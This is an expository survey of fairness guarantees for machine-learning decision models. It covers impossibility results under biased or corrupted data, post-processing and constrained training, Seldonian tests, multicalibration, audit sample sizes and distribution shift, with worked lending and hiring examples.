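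Blum and Stangl compare equal opportunity with equal error rates and with reweighting. Reweighting gives group B's positive records more weight until that group's recorded base rate matches group A's.

| | Qualified people missing | Wrong labels | Both kinds of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Recovers, under a condition | Recovers, under a condition | Recovers, under two conditions |
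| Equal error rates | Recovers, under a condition | Fails | Fails |
| Reweighting | Recovers | Recovers | Fails |

Requiring equal error rates fails when labels are wrong because the best rule accepts qualified people whom the reviewers rejected, and the records count them as false positives. Reweighting can fail when two biases cancel out in the base rate. Suppose group B has 60 qualified and 180 unqualified people. If the reviewers mislabel half of the qualified people and two thirds of the unqualified people are missing from the records, the recorded base rate is still 25 percent, so reweighting changes nothing.

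Blum and Stangl also dismiss equal selection rates, which is right when people are missing from the data but probably too pessimistic when only the labels are wrong. Wrong labels do not change anyone's features, so the best rule still selects the same share of each group in the biased data. Favier and colleagues conclude that equalizing selection rates brings a model closer to the fair one in that case.

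*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result on equal opportunity to any data distribution and any set of candidate rules, provided that the most accurate rule is fair and robust and the bias stays within certain limits. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) instead assumes that whoever assigned the labels was biased but otherwise tried to be accurate. Its method corrects for the bias by changing how much each record counts, without changing the labels.

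All this depends on the assumption. The records in the example could also come from a version of world 2, where only 45 of every 100 promising applicants in group B really are qualified. Given the same data, the algorithm would return the same rule, but the constraint would now make the model less accurate.

### When some records could contain anything

Blum and Stangl's reviewers make one kind of mistake, but Konstantinov and Lampert (2021) study mistakes of any form in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*. Each record has a probability α of being exposed to an adversary, who knows the learning algorithm and the true population and can replace the record with anything.

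Their proof is a more precise version of the two-worlds argument. They construct two populations that differ only in a few rare types of record, with a different best rule for each. The adversary adds records of the types that are typical of the other population, until both produce the same data. Whatever algorithm the developer uses, in at least one of the populations it will pick the wrong rule at least half the time. The resulting gap in selection rates exceeds the best achievable gap by at least

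α / [2s(1 − s)(1 − α)],

where s is the smaller group's share of the population, up to a maximum excess of 100 percentage points. This holds however much data the developer has.

If the adversary controls 1 percent of the records, the excess is about 2 points when the groups are of equal size, 5.6 points when the smaller group is 10 percent of the population, and about 26 points when it is 2 percent. Altering a fixed share of all records can do more damage to a small group because the altered records make up more of that group's data. Konstantinov and Lampert also construct cases in which the chosen rule is as accurate as possible and the gap is still too large, so checking overall accuracy would not reveal the problem.

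These results apply to some sets of candidate rules and not to others. If the set includes a rule that approves everyone, a developer can always pick it and get equal selection rates, whatever the adversary does. Konstantinov and Lampert also prove that suitable algorithms keep the damage within a constant multiple of the lower bound, so the harm is limited when corruption is low and the minority group is large enough.

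Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023) show in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise* that fair learning can tolerate corrupted data better if the model may replace its usual decision with a weighted coin toss for some randomly chosen people. Under equal selection rates, the loss of accuracy is at most proportional to α, the share of training data that is corrupted, just as it is without any fairness constraint. Under equal opportunity, the loss can grow with the square root of α, which is much larger than α when α is small. Under equal error rates, even a small amount of corruption can cause a large loss.

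Blum and colleagues require the model to be fair only on the corrupted data. They show that if a group makes up 10 percent of the population, corrupting 1 percent of the records can shift its measured selection rate by up to about 9 percentage points. A model that selects groups at equal rates on the corrupted data could therefore have a gap of about that size in reality.

Developers rarely face an adversary with complete knowledge, and Konstantinov and Lampert describe their model as mostly of theoretical interest. But the model matters to anyone who wants to promise fairness whatever is wrong with the data, because that promise has to hold in the worst case.

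### The No-Free-Fairness theorems

Than (2026) argues in *No-Free-Fairness* that unfairness would persist even if the data were clean. The paper's three theorems concern the task, the learning algorithm and the type of model. They compare groups by the ratio of their average errors, or of some other loss.

The first theorem concerns a group that is hard to predict. Let s be the group's share of the population, E₁ its error rate under some rule, E₂ everyone else's error rate, and R = E₂/E₁. Parity means R = 1. Let m be the group's irreducible error, the lowest that any rule using the available features can reach, and suppose m is above zero. The overall error is

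E = s·E₁ + (1 − s)·E₂ = [s + (1 − s)R]·E₁.

The theorem's two inequalities both use the fact that no rule can make E₁ less than m. If R is at most 1, then s ≥ sR, so the bracket is at least R and E ≥ R·m. If R is above 1, dropping the first s from the bracket gives E ≥ (1 − s)R·m.

Suppose the hard group is 30 percent of the population with an irreducible error of 20 percent, and everyone else can reach 5 percent. The best overall error is 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 5 = 9.5 percent. If both groups must have the same error rate, the overall error is at least 20 percent. Among 1,000 people, mistakes rise from 95 to at least 200. At that minimum, all 105 extra mistakes happen to people outside the hard group, while the hard group's error stays at 20 percent. This is levelling down, which means closing a gap by making the better-off group worse off while helping no one.

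Partial parity costs less. The table gives the lowest overall error for several values of R, and the theorem's bound.

| R | Hard group's error | Everyone else's error | Overall error | Theorem's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (no constraint) | 20% | 5% | 9.5% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 10% | 13% | 10% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 16% | 17.2% | 16% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The trade-off arises only when one group is harder to predict than the other, so Than's conclusion that "any decision rule is either bad or unfair" is too strong. If both groups had an irreducible error of 20 percent, parity would add no error. The irreducible error also depends on the features. If the employer finds a better test of skill for the hard group, m falls and parity adds less error.

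Than also suggests that the theorem covers more fairness criteria than it does. It includes equal selection rates by treating each selection as a cost. But a rule that selects nobody has zero cost, so there is no irreducible cost and the theorem does not apply. That rule also produces no false positives, and a rule that selects everybody produces no false negatives, so the theorem does not apply to those error rates either. The theorem is informative about total error and other costs that no trivial rule can remove.

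The second theorem covers noise-free tasks, where some rule makes no errors. Than replaces E₁ in the ratio with a floor c whenever E₁ is smaller than c, to avoid dividing by tiny numbers. Than proves that for any learning algorithm and any number n of training examples, there is a noise-free task on which the expected ratio is at least 1/4. Than interprets this to mean that "no learning procedure can consistently avoid unequal performance across groups".

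That does not follow, because the ratio at parity is 1, which is greater than 1/4. A rule that tosses a coin for each person has an error of 50 percent in both groups on every such task, so its ratio is exactly 1 as long as c is at most 0.5. The rule is useless, but it performs equally for both groups and satisfies the theorem.

To get the 1/4, Than gives everyone in one group a negative label, divides everyone else into at least 2n cells and labels each cell by a coin toss. The n training examples fall in at most half of the cells. In the other cells, any guess is wrong with probability 1/2, so the expected error outside the group is at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The denominator of the ratio is at most 1, so the ratio is at least as large as this error.

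The theorem therefore bounds the error on one part of the population. It shows that clean data do not guarantee accuracy when the developer can assume nothing about the task. A sensible algorithm would get the easy group right and make mistakes elsewhere, which would be a real disparity, but proving that this must happen would require also assuming that the algorithm is accurate on the easy group. The proof does not support Than's explanation that small groups are harder to learn, although this is often true. The named group is the easy one, and its size does not affect the 1/4.

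Than also argues that strict relative fairness can require exponentially many training examples, but the argument does not establish a trade-off between fairness and the amount of data. It uses a lower bound of c(1 − s)/4 on the worst-case overall error and lets c shrink slowly as the data grow. The same proof gives a lower bound of (1 − s)/4 whatever c is. If s is 30 percent, the worst-case error is therefore at least 17.5 percent for any number of examples. Changing c changes only how Than measures disparity.

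The third theorem extends the first to a limited type of model. If no model of that type can get a group's error below some positive level, that level replaces m, and the rest of the proof is the same. In the example, if the employer used a simple scorecard with an error of at least 30 percent on the hard group, parity would raise the overall error to at least 30 percent. A more flexible model could lower that minimum to 20 percent without new data. Than suggests that such limits may explain why bias persists in large language models, but does not measure them for any model.

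### Guarantees with stated assumptions

These proofs show that a single dataset of unknown quality is not enough to guarantee that a model is fair with respect to people's true qualifications. They also rule out guaranteeing both equal errors and the lowest possible overall error for every task. They do not rule out a promise about selection rates, which a developer can measure without knowing who is qualified, or reducing bias under an assumption that the developer states and supports with evidence.

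That evidence has to come from outside the training records. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) notes that fairness papers often acknowledge label bias but rarely measure it, and describes a way to detect it in human judgments when an independent source of truth is available. The employer could have a second panel review a random sample of rejected applicants, or hire some of them and see how they perform. Konstantinov and Lampert cite earlier work in which even a small set of verified records greatly improved learning from corrupted data.

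Without such evidence, a developer can still calculate how much a conclusion depends on the assumption. Fogliato and colleagues do this for COMPAS, whose labels record arrests rather than crimes. For simplicity, they treat the arrest records of Black defendants as accurate. They then suppose that white defendants reoffended at the same rate as Black defendants, which would mean that another 12 percent of white defendants reoffended without being caught.

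Applied to ProPublica's figures, their formulas give a true false positive rate for white defendants of between about 5 and 29 percent, compared with 45 percent for Black defendants. The false negative rate for white defendants would be between about 36 and 60 percent, compared with 28 percent for Black defendants. Where the rates for white defendants fall in these ranges depends on how COMPAS had rated the people whom the police missed. White defendants therefore still have the lower false positive rate and the higher false negative rate, even though the base rates are now equal. The size of these gaps is much less certain, and the gap in false positive rates could be anywhere from about 16 to 40 percentage points.

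## Guarantees that can be proved, and the conditions they need

Once a developer has stated its assumptions, it can prove a good deal about a model. The four main families of provable guarantee differ in what the developer has to change, what the theorem covers, and how much the developer must know about the people it judges.

### Adjusting cutoffs after training

The simplest method changes how the lender uses the model's scores without changing the model. Hardt and colleagues start by plotting each group's true positive rate against its false positive rate at every possible cutoff. This plot, called an ROC curve, shows which pairs of error rates the lender can reach for that group. The lender can also reach points below the curve by choosing at random between two cutoffs. To equalize error rates, the lender picks the point with the lowest expected loss among those it can reach for every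 group.

Suppose a lender's model has true and false positive rates of 80 and 20 percent in group A, and 90 and 10 percent in group B. If the lender reverses the decision for a random eighth of group B, that group's rates also become 80 and 20 percent. This is levelling down, since group B's errors double and nobody in group A gains. Hardt and colleagues argue that it gives the lender a useful incentive to improve its predictions about group A, because poor ones now cost it money.

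They prove that the adjusted rule has exactly equal error rates across groups, and that its expected loss is no higher than that of any other rule with equal error rates based on the same scores and group memberships. They also prove a bound for imperfect scores. If a mistake's loss is at most 1, and the score's error rates are within d of the best possible score's at every cutoff in every group, the adjusted rule's expected loss exceeds that of the best fair rule by at most 2√2·d. When d is 0.01 (one percentage point), the bound is about 0.028.

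These proofs assume that the lender knows the true error rates. If it estimates them from a sample, the error rates will be only roughly equal across groups. The lender also has to know each applicant's group when it decides, and it will sometimes treat two applicants with the same score differently because of their group.

### Training under constraints

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, build the fairness criterion into training. For equal selection rates, their algorithm works as follows:

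1. Train a model in the ordinary way.
2. Compare each group's selection rate with the overall rate.
3. Raise the cost of approving people in groups that the model approves too often, and lower it in the others.
4. Retrain with the new costs, and repeat until changing them further would make little difference.

With two groups, the cost changes cancel out over the whole dataset. If group A makes up 75 percent of the data and each approval there adds 0.1 to the cost, each approval in group B subtracts 0.3.

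The result is a collection of models, and the lender draws one at random for each decision, so two identical applicants can get different answers. In return, the lender needs to know people's groups only during training.

The theorem says that with high probability, every group a satisfies

|selection rate of a − overall selection rate| ≤ c + (a term that shrinks like 1/√nₐ),

where c is the chosen tolerance and nₐ is the number of training examples from group a. The 1/√nₐ rate holds for most types of model. Halving the extra term takes four times as many examples from that group. The model's error is also close to the lowest that the constraint allows.

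The constants in the proof are large. If 10,000 of 40,000 training examples come from group A, the allowance for sampling error in that group is at least 5.6 percentage points at 96 percent confidence. The theorem is good evidence that the method works with enough data, but a developer who wants to promise a smaller margin in a contract should test the finished model on fresh data.

The tolerance limits each group's distance from the overall rate, so two groups on opposite sides of that rate can differ by up to twice the tolerance. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), which proposes standard information sheets for such methods, gives this doubled limit for a simpler variant that selects a single model. Even the doubled limit is not guaranteed for that variant, because Agarwal and colleagues warn that selecting a single model may modestly violate the constraints. They also warn that their guarantees become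 "vacuous" if the developer demands contradictory criteria.

### Testing before release

Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, put a test at the end of training and allow the algorithm to return nothing. They call such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The guarantee is

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ,

where D is the training data, a(D) is the model that algorithm a produces from it, and g is positive when the model behaves unacceptably. For the Ohio loan, g could be the gap in approval rates minus 0.05, with δ also set at 0.05.

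The algorithm splits the data in two. It uses one part to find a candidate model that is accurate and likely to pass the test, and the other to calculate an upper limit on g at the required confidence. If that limit is zero or less, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise, it returns "no solution found".

Thomas and colleagues tested Seldonian algorithms on data from 43,303 Brazilian students, predicting university grades from entrance exams. Standard methods predicted grades too high for men and too low for women, with a difference of about 0.3 points on a four-point scale. The Seldonian algorithms kept the difference within 0.05 points with approximately 95 percent probability. The probability is approximate because they use standard statistical approximations, which the paper calls "reasonable but false assumptions".

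The guarantee covers the algorithm, but a customer can easily mistake it for a guarantee about the particular model they received. Suppose 100 lenders run the algorithm on separate datasets and 90 of them get "no solution found". Returning no model counts as fair, so five of the ten returned models could exceed the tolerance without breaking the 95 percent guarantee. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) points out that an algorithm could satisfy the guarantee by never returning a model, so a customer should ask how often it returns one. The guarantee no longer holds if a lender keeps trying new splits of the data until some model passes.

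A lender that buys a finished model can run the same kind of test on it. But *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that a Seldonian algorithm certifies only its own solutions and cannot regulate a model trained by another algorithm.

### Calibration for many overlapping groups

The section on conflicting criteria described a score of 0.7 that was right on average for both men and women, although the true rate was 90 percent for the young and 50 percent for the old. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) addresses this problem with multicalibration. The developer specifies a collection of groups, which can overlap and need not be defined by protected attributes. A score is α-multicalibrated if, in every group, people with score v turn out positive at a rate within α of v. The definition exempts very small sets of people.

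The algorithm searches for a group and a score value where the actual rate differs from the score by more than α, changes those people's scores to match the rate, and repeats the search. In the example, it would move the young people's scores to 0.9 and the old people's to 0.5, which reduces the squared error by 0.2², or 0.04, per person. Each shift brings the scores closer to the true probabilities, and squared error cannot fall below zero, so the corrections must eventually stop.

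The number of examples the proof requires grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, so going from a thousand groups to a million only doubles it. Halving α for greater precision multiplies the requirement by about 45, and allowing groups a quarter of the size multiplies it by eight. Computing time can also become a problem because it grows in proportion to the number of groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that, under cryptographic assumptions, no algorithm can avoid a heavy dependence on that number in general.

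They also prove that multicalibration adds less than 6α to a model's squared error, and describe this as almost no loss of accuracy. That is true only if α is tiny. When α is 0.01, the bound is 0.06, which is the squared error of a score that is wrong by about 24 percentage points for everyone. The proof is more reassuring than the bound because it shows that large corrections make the model more accurate.

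Multicalibration does not equalize error rates. Tay-Sachs disease, for example, is more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population, so accurate predictions may produce more false positives among them. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues think a genetics company should accept this and predict accurately within each population. They also say their method does not address "unfair" data.

### How many people a test needs

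Whichever method a developer uses, a customer may want to check the result on a sample. If a model approves shares p₁ and p₂ of two groups, and an auditor samples n people from each, the 95 percent margin of error on the gap is about

1.96 × √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/n].

With both rates near 30 percent, the part in square brackets is 0.42/n. A margin of two percentage points then requires n = 1.96² × 0.42/0.02², or about 4,034 people per group.

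| Margin of error on the gap | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 646 |
| 2 points | 4,034 |
| 1 point | 16,135 |
| 0.5 points | 64,539 |
| 0.1 points | about 1.6 million |

The formula uses the normal approximation. Hoeffding's inequality, which Thomas and colleagues use for their strict guarantees, needs no approximation but would require 9,223 people per group for a margin of two points.

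A margin of error of two points may not be enough to show that a gap is below five points. If the true gap is three points, about half of all samples will show a larger gap, and their intervals will extend past five. To have a 90 percent chance of showing that this gap is below five, the developer needs about 11,000 people per group. A developer who plans to promise a five-point tolerance should therefore aim for a gap well below five points.

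### Why no test can certify a gap of zero

Suppose an auditor wants a test that certifies lenders whose approval rates for two groups are exactly equal, and that wrongly certifies any other lender at most 5 percent of the time. One lender approves exactly 30 percent of both groups. A second lender makes the same decisions, except that it approves one more person per million in group B. If the auditor samples 1,000 people from each group, the chance that the two lenders' decisions differ for anyone in the sample is at most 1 in 1,000.

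The test certifies the second lender at most 5 percent of the time, so it can certify the first at most 5.1 percent of the time. The extra 0.1 percentage point shrinks toward zero as the second lender's gap does. The test must therefore refuse a lender whose gap is zero at least 95 percent of the time. An auditor could do just as well by ignoring the data and certifying one lender in twenty at random. A larger sample does not help, because the same argument works with a smaller gap.

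There are two ways to establish a gap of exactly zero, but neither is much use to a customer. An auditor who counts every decision from last year may find no gap, but that result applies only to last year. A lender can also guarantee a gap of zero, for instance by approving everybody or drawing lots.

### How recent certificates are worded

Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, issue a "certificate of fairness" when the confidence interval for a gap contains zero. This treats a failure to find a difference as evidence that there is none. It also makes a certificate easier to get with less data, because smaller samples give wider intervals. If a lender approves 30 of 100 people sampled from one group and 40 of 100 from another, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −3 to 23 percentage points, so the lender would get a certificate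 despite a measured gap of ten points.

Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, compare the gap with a tolerance chosen in advance instead of with zero. They certify a violation if the lower confidence limit on the gap exceeds the tolerance. This protects developers from false accusations, but failing to find a violation does not show that the gap is acceptable.

To certify compliance, an auditor has to check the upper limit instead. *What Can a Leaderboard Certify?* (2026) uses a rule like this, but for fair comparisons between AI research agents rather than groups of people. It calls a comparison "empirically certified" at confidence 1 − δ if the estimated unfairness plus its margin of error is within the tolerance. The table shows all three rules applied to a measured gap of 2.5 points, with a tolerance of five.

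| People per group | 95% interval | Contains zero? | Violation certified? | Compliance certified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 646 | −2.5 to 7.5 | Yes, so "fair" | No | No |
| 4,034 | 0.5 to 4.5 | No, so not "fair" | No | Yes |

A contract should use the compliance rule because a developer that collects more data gains a certificate under that rule but loses its certificate under the zero rule.

Other recent guarantees also give a tolerance and a confidence level. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) guarantees, with confidence 1 − δ, that no model later built on its features will have a gap in selection rates above ε. This guarantee is compatible with Matsui Smola and Smola's proof that fair features can be useless, because that proof also required equality among people with the same outcome. *PAC-Bayesian Generalization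 Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers* (2026) bounds both error and unfairness on unseen data, including for models that make no random choices.

When an auditor checks many groups at once, the limits must hold for all of them together. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) constructs such limits and warns that the simplest method, a single correction wide enough for the smallest group, makes them too cautious to be practical for any group.

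### Wrong labels and wrong groups

A guarantee about error rates covers only errors measured against the recorded labels. Suppose a model's recorded true and false positive rates are 80 and 20 percent in both groups, and group A's labels are correct. In group B, 500 of 1,000 people are qualified, but reviewers wrongly rejected a random 100 of them, so 600 people have negative labels. The model approves 120 of those 600, and about 80 of the 120 are qualified people the reviewers misjudged. The actual false positive rate in group B is therefore about 40 out of 500, or 8 percent. An auditor would certify equal false positive rates when the actual gap is about 12 points, and as the previous section showed, the records alone may not reveal the mistake. A guarantee about selection rates avoids this problem because selection rates don't depend on the labels.

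All of these guarantees need data on group membership at some stage, except that multicalibration can use any groups the developer can identify from the features. Errors in recorded membership usually make gaps look smaller. Suppose a lender approves 40 percent of one group and 32 percent of another, equally large group. If a random fifth of each group is recorded as belonging to the other, the measured rates are 38.4 and 33.6 percent. The measured gap is then 4.8 points instead of eight, so with enough data the lender would pass a test that allows a gap of up to five points.

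If nobody has recorded group membership, the developer cannot calculate the gap between groups. Agarwal and colleagues describe training a fair model without that information as an open problem.

### When the population changes

The result of a fairness test on last year's applicants holds for this year's only if the two populations are alike. Suppose a lender approves 50 percent of men, 55 percent of women with an employer and 35 percent of self-employed women. If a quarter of last year's female applicants were self-employed, the lender approved 50 percent of women overall, and the gap between men and women was zero. If half of this year's female applicants are self-employed, the gap will be five points, although the model has not changed.

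*Fairness Guarantees Under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) extends the Seldonian approach to changes of this kind. The developer supplies the new proportions, or a range for each (*A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments*, 2022). The algorithm trains a model on one part of the data and uses the other part to calculate an upper limit on unfairness in the new population. It returns no model if that limit is too high. In the example, if the lender expects between 20 and 50 percent of female applicants to be self-employed, the limit has to allow for a gap of five points plus sampling error. The guarantee also depends on the approval rates within each subgroup staying the same.

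A change in base rates affects different criteria differently. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) studies populations in which each group's base rate changes but people with the same outcome in the same group still look the same. Equal error rates survive such a change and equal selection rates generally do not. With a true positive rate of 80 percent and a false positive rate of 20 percent, a group with base rate p has a selection rate of

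0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.6p.

If both groups have a base rate of 50 percent, the model selects 50 percent of each. If group B's base rate falls to 40 percent, its selection rate falls to 44 percent. The paper proves that, apart from degenerate cases, no useful model can keep selection rates equal under both sets of base rates. However, the developer can detect the change without new labels by observing the 44 percent selection rate and solving the equation for p, which gives 0.4.

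Other changes can alter people's features without changing how those features relate to outcomes. Under such changes, *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) finds that equal selection rates are potentially most fragile when a group's selection rate is close to 50 percent. A lender that approves half of its applicants therefore has more reason to worry than one that approves 2 percent, at least if it measures the gap between groups as a difference in approval rates.

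Recent work allows for broader changes. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) calculates the largest gap in any population within a chosen distance of the test data. The distance measures how much people's records would have to change to turn the test data into that population. The guarantee still assumes "trusted labels and sensitive attributes". Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, derive guarantees for a range of demographic compositions, so the developer need not know which one the model will encounter.

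All of these methods require the developer to assume a limit on the change. A wider limit is more likely to cover the change that actually happens, but it permits a larger gap. The developer cannot tell from the original test data whether the limit is wide enough, and has to justify it with other evidence, such as how much the applicant pool changed in previous years.

### When people react to the model

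People may also change their behavior in response to the model. Suppose a lender approves half of all men and half of all women. Applicants then learn that closing unused credit cards raises their scores, and doing so gets another 8 percent of men and 2 percent of women over the cutoff. The approval rates are now 58 percent for men and 52 percent for women. Rejected people might also tell their friends not to apply, which would change who is in the next sample.

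A guarantee for a fixed population does not cover the later effects of decisions, such as what happens to people after they get a loan. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* extends the Seldonian test to these effects, but the developer needs historical data to estimate them, and a new kind of decision may have no such data.

### Fair parts can make an unfair system

Even if every condition holds, the guarantee covers only one model, and people often face several. Dwork and Ilvento (2018) prove in *Fairness Under Composition* that models that are fair separately can be unfair together. In one example, two groups have the same average chance of loan approval, but the chances vary more within group A. The table shows the results when everyone applies to two lenders that use the same rule and decide independently.

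| | Approved by one lender | Approved by at least one of two |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, first half | 100% | 100% |
| Group A, second half | 50% | 75% |
| Group A, average | 75% | 87.5% |
| Group B, everyone | 75% | 93.75% |

Each lender has a gap of zero, but the gap in who gets a loan is 6.25 points. Dwork and Ilvento do not think this particular gap is a serious injustice, because the individuals' chances are closer together than before.

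Two lenders that are each individually fair can also be unfair in combination. Suppose two applicants are 0.1 apart on the scale that individual fairness uses, so their chances of approval may differ by at most 10 percentage points. Each lender independently approves the first applicant with a probability of 20 percent and the second with a probability of 10 percent. The applicants' chances of getting at least one loan are then 36 and 19 percent, a difference of 17 points, which exceeds the limit. Dwork and Ilvento show that adding a lender does not cause such a violation if everyone already has at least a 50 percent chance of a loan and the new lender is individually fair and approves everyone with at least 50 percent probability.

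Competition between systems causes a different problem. Suppose a website has room for one advertisement. An employer bids to show a job ad to half of all qualified men and half of all qualified women. A grocer bids for 60 percent of these women and 20 percent of these men, independently of the employer, and always outbids it. The job ad then reaches 40 percent of the men (80 percent of 50) but only 20 percent of the women (40 percent of 50), even though the employer treated both sexes identically and would pass any test of its own bidding.

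The website can fix this by choosing one of the two advertisers at random before it looks at their bids. The job ad then reaches 25 percent of each sex, but the site shows fewer ads because it leaves the space empty whenever the chosen advertiser does not want that visitor.

The order of decisions can also affect fairness. If a company interviews candidates one at a time and gives each a 50 percent chance of the job until somebody gets it, the first candidate's chance is 50 percent and the third's is 12.5 percent. Friends of employees may have an advantage because they hear about the job first and apply early. Putting the candidates in random order removes this advantage.

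The employer in the advertising example might try to close the gap on its own by bidding more for women. Dwork and Ilvento point out that this can fail if the grocer mainly targets new mothers. The employer's higher bids win ad slots for other women, but the grocer still outbids it for new mothers. The job ad then reaches equal shares of men and women but hardly any new mothers. The employer's data would probably not reveal this, because employers often do not record who has children, and in some places the law forbids them to ask.

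## Experiments on reducing bias in prediction models

Equalizing error rates between groups can lead to many more mistakes. In the earlier example, where one group was hard to predict, it more than doubled them. Only experiments can show how often this happens with real data. Most of the large experiments date from 2020 to 2024 and used the standard models of those years, on images or on tables of records about people.

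### Sharing out a fixed number of places

Public programs often have too few places for everyone in need. *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) measured how much accuracy such programs lose by treating groups equally.

| Program | Places | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach to people at risk of returning to jail (Johnson County, Kansas) | 500 people | White and non-white |
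| Housing safety inspections (San Jose, California) | Too few for all 4,500 properties each year | Richer and poorer neighborhoods |
| Support for students at risk of dropping out (San Salvador) | 10,000 students | Students much older than their classmates, and others |
| Help for teachers' crowdfunding appeals (DonorsChoose website) | 1,000 projects | Schools with more and fewer poor students |

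The first three cases came from work with public agencies. The researchers devised the fourth so that others could repeat the analysis on public data.

They measured fairness by equal opportunity, which requires the list to reach the same share of the people in need in every group. They measured accuracy by precision, the share of places on the list that went to people in need. They gave each group its own cutoff, kept the total number of places fixed, and tested the cutoffs on a later period than the one used to set them.

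Without adjustment, the favored group's true positive rate was between 50 and 250 percent higher than the other group's. Adjustment greatly reduced these disparities, and precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any of the four cases. This held in Johnson County for every list size the researchers tried. They also tried choosing a different model for each racial group. This was less reliable for Hispanic people, who made up only about 11 percent of the data.

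A hypothetical example shows how the loss in accuracy can be so small. Suppose a county has 500 places and takes 40 of them from white people just above the cutoff, 20 of whom would have returned to jail. It gives those places to 40 non-white people just below the cutoff, 19 of whom would have returned.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| White people reached, of 1,000 who would return to jail | 220 (22%) | 200 (20%) |
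| Non-white people reached, of 500 who would return to jail | 80 (16%) | 99 (19.8%) |
| Precision of the list | 300 of 500 (60%) | 299 of 500 (59.8%) |

The exchange lowers precision only slightly because the two sets of people have nearly the same risk. If the model predicted poorly for non-white people, so that only a fifth of those just below the cutoff would have returned to jail, the county would have to move about 67 places and precision would fall to 56 percent. Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that the loss of precision could be larger in such cases and where programs have more places, but they did not test either explanation.

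The program's limited resources also restrict what equal opportunity can achieve. San Salvador had about 300,000 students. If 15 to 29 percent of them dropped out, as in the country as a whole, even a perfect list of 10,000 students would include only about 11 to 22 percent of the dropouts. A program that satisfies equal opportunity would therefore still miss most of the students in need, at the same rate in each group.

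### Simple adjustment against elaborate methods

Separate cutoffs are the oldest and simplest method for equalizing error rates, and researchers have since published hundreds of papers that claim to improve on them. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested that claim with 11,000 models. They used five prediction tasks from US census surveys, with 0.6 to 2.3 million records each, and a smaller survey of medical care. They compared four ordinary learning algorithms and 16 combinations of a learning algorithm with a fairness method.

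"Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness" identifies two flaws in earlier comparisons. First, researchers usually adjusted each group's cutoff until error rates were exactly equal across groups, while the rival methods left some gap. If a new method is 81 percent accurate with a five-point gap, and adjusted cutoffs give 79 percent with no gap, the new method may look better only because it didn't have to close the gap. Second, the rival methods often started from a more accurate model.

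To remove both flaws, Cruz and Hardt first undid the fairness constraint in every trained model by choosing whatever cutoffs made it most accurate. They then picked the most accurate model on each task and adjusted its cutoffs again for each size of gap. In all 11 test scenarios, this model matched or beat every other model at every gap, within the margin of error. Agarwal and colleagues' method of training under constraints took at least ten times as long as ordinary training.

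On three of the five census tasks, the most accurate underlying model came from one of the more elaborate methods. Cruz and Hardt tested only tables, not images or text, and their margins of error on the medical survey were wide. Theorists have also constructed cases in which adjusting cutoffs is not the best method. A lender that is not allowed to use an applicant's race in its decisions cannot use separate cutoffs for racial groups.

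The choice of groups also had a large effect on the gap in error rates. When Cruz and Hardt compared four racial groups on the income task, the most accurate model had a gap of 38 percentage points. With only the two largest groups, the gap was 16 points. On two other tasks, the gap between the two largest groups was below one point before anyone tried to reduce it, so any fairness method would look successful there.

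A newer comparison, *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026), also favors the conventional methods. They consistently did better on real-world tables than methods that ask a large language model to classify each record and try to reduce bias through the wording of the prompt and the choice of examples.

### Why a small cost is compatible with the proofs

Each of these experiments equalized only some measures of fairness, so none attempted what the impossibility theorems rule out. Rodolfa and colleagues equalized only the true positive rate. By Chouldechova's identity, precision or the false positive rate still had to differ between the groups wherever base rates differed. Cruz and Hardt equalized both error rates, which leaves precision unequal. They showed how to reach a given gap in error rates with the smallest loss of accuracy, though some loss may remain.

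Than's bound on the accuracy lost by enforcing parity is large only when outcomes are much harder to predict for one group than for the other. An agency whose records are about equally informative for both groups can therefore expect to lose little accuracy.

Short lists reduce the conflict further, because the minimum gaps in Matsui Smola and Smola's bound shrink with the signal (the true positive rate minus the false positive rate). A list that reaches 20 percent of the people in need has a signal of at most 0.2. If base rates differ by ten percentage points, the minimum total gap is then at most 0.02, which is easy to overlook. With a signal of 0.6, the minimum would be 0.06.

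### Who pays for a smaller gap

Average accuracy does not show which people a method helps and which it harms. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) describes a hypothetical model that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. A hospital could label more borderline Black patients as high-risk, which would catch more cancers but also cause more false alarms. If a gap remains when the hospital can accept no more false alarms, it can still close the gap by relabeling some white patients as low-risk. Doctors would then miss more cancers in white patients, and no Black patient would benefit.

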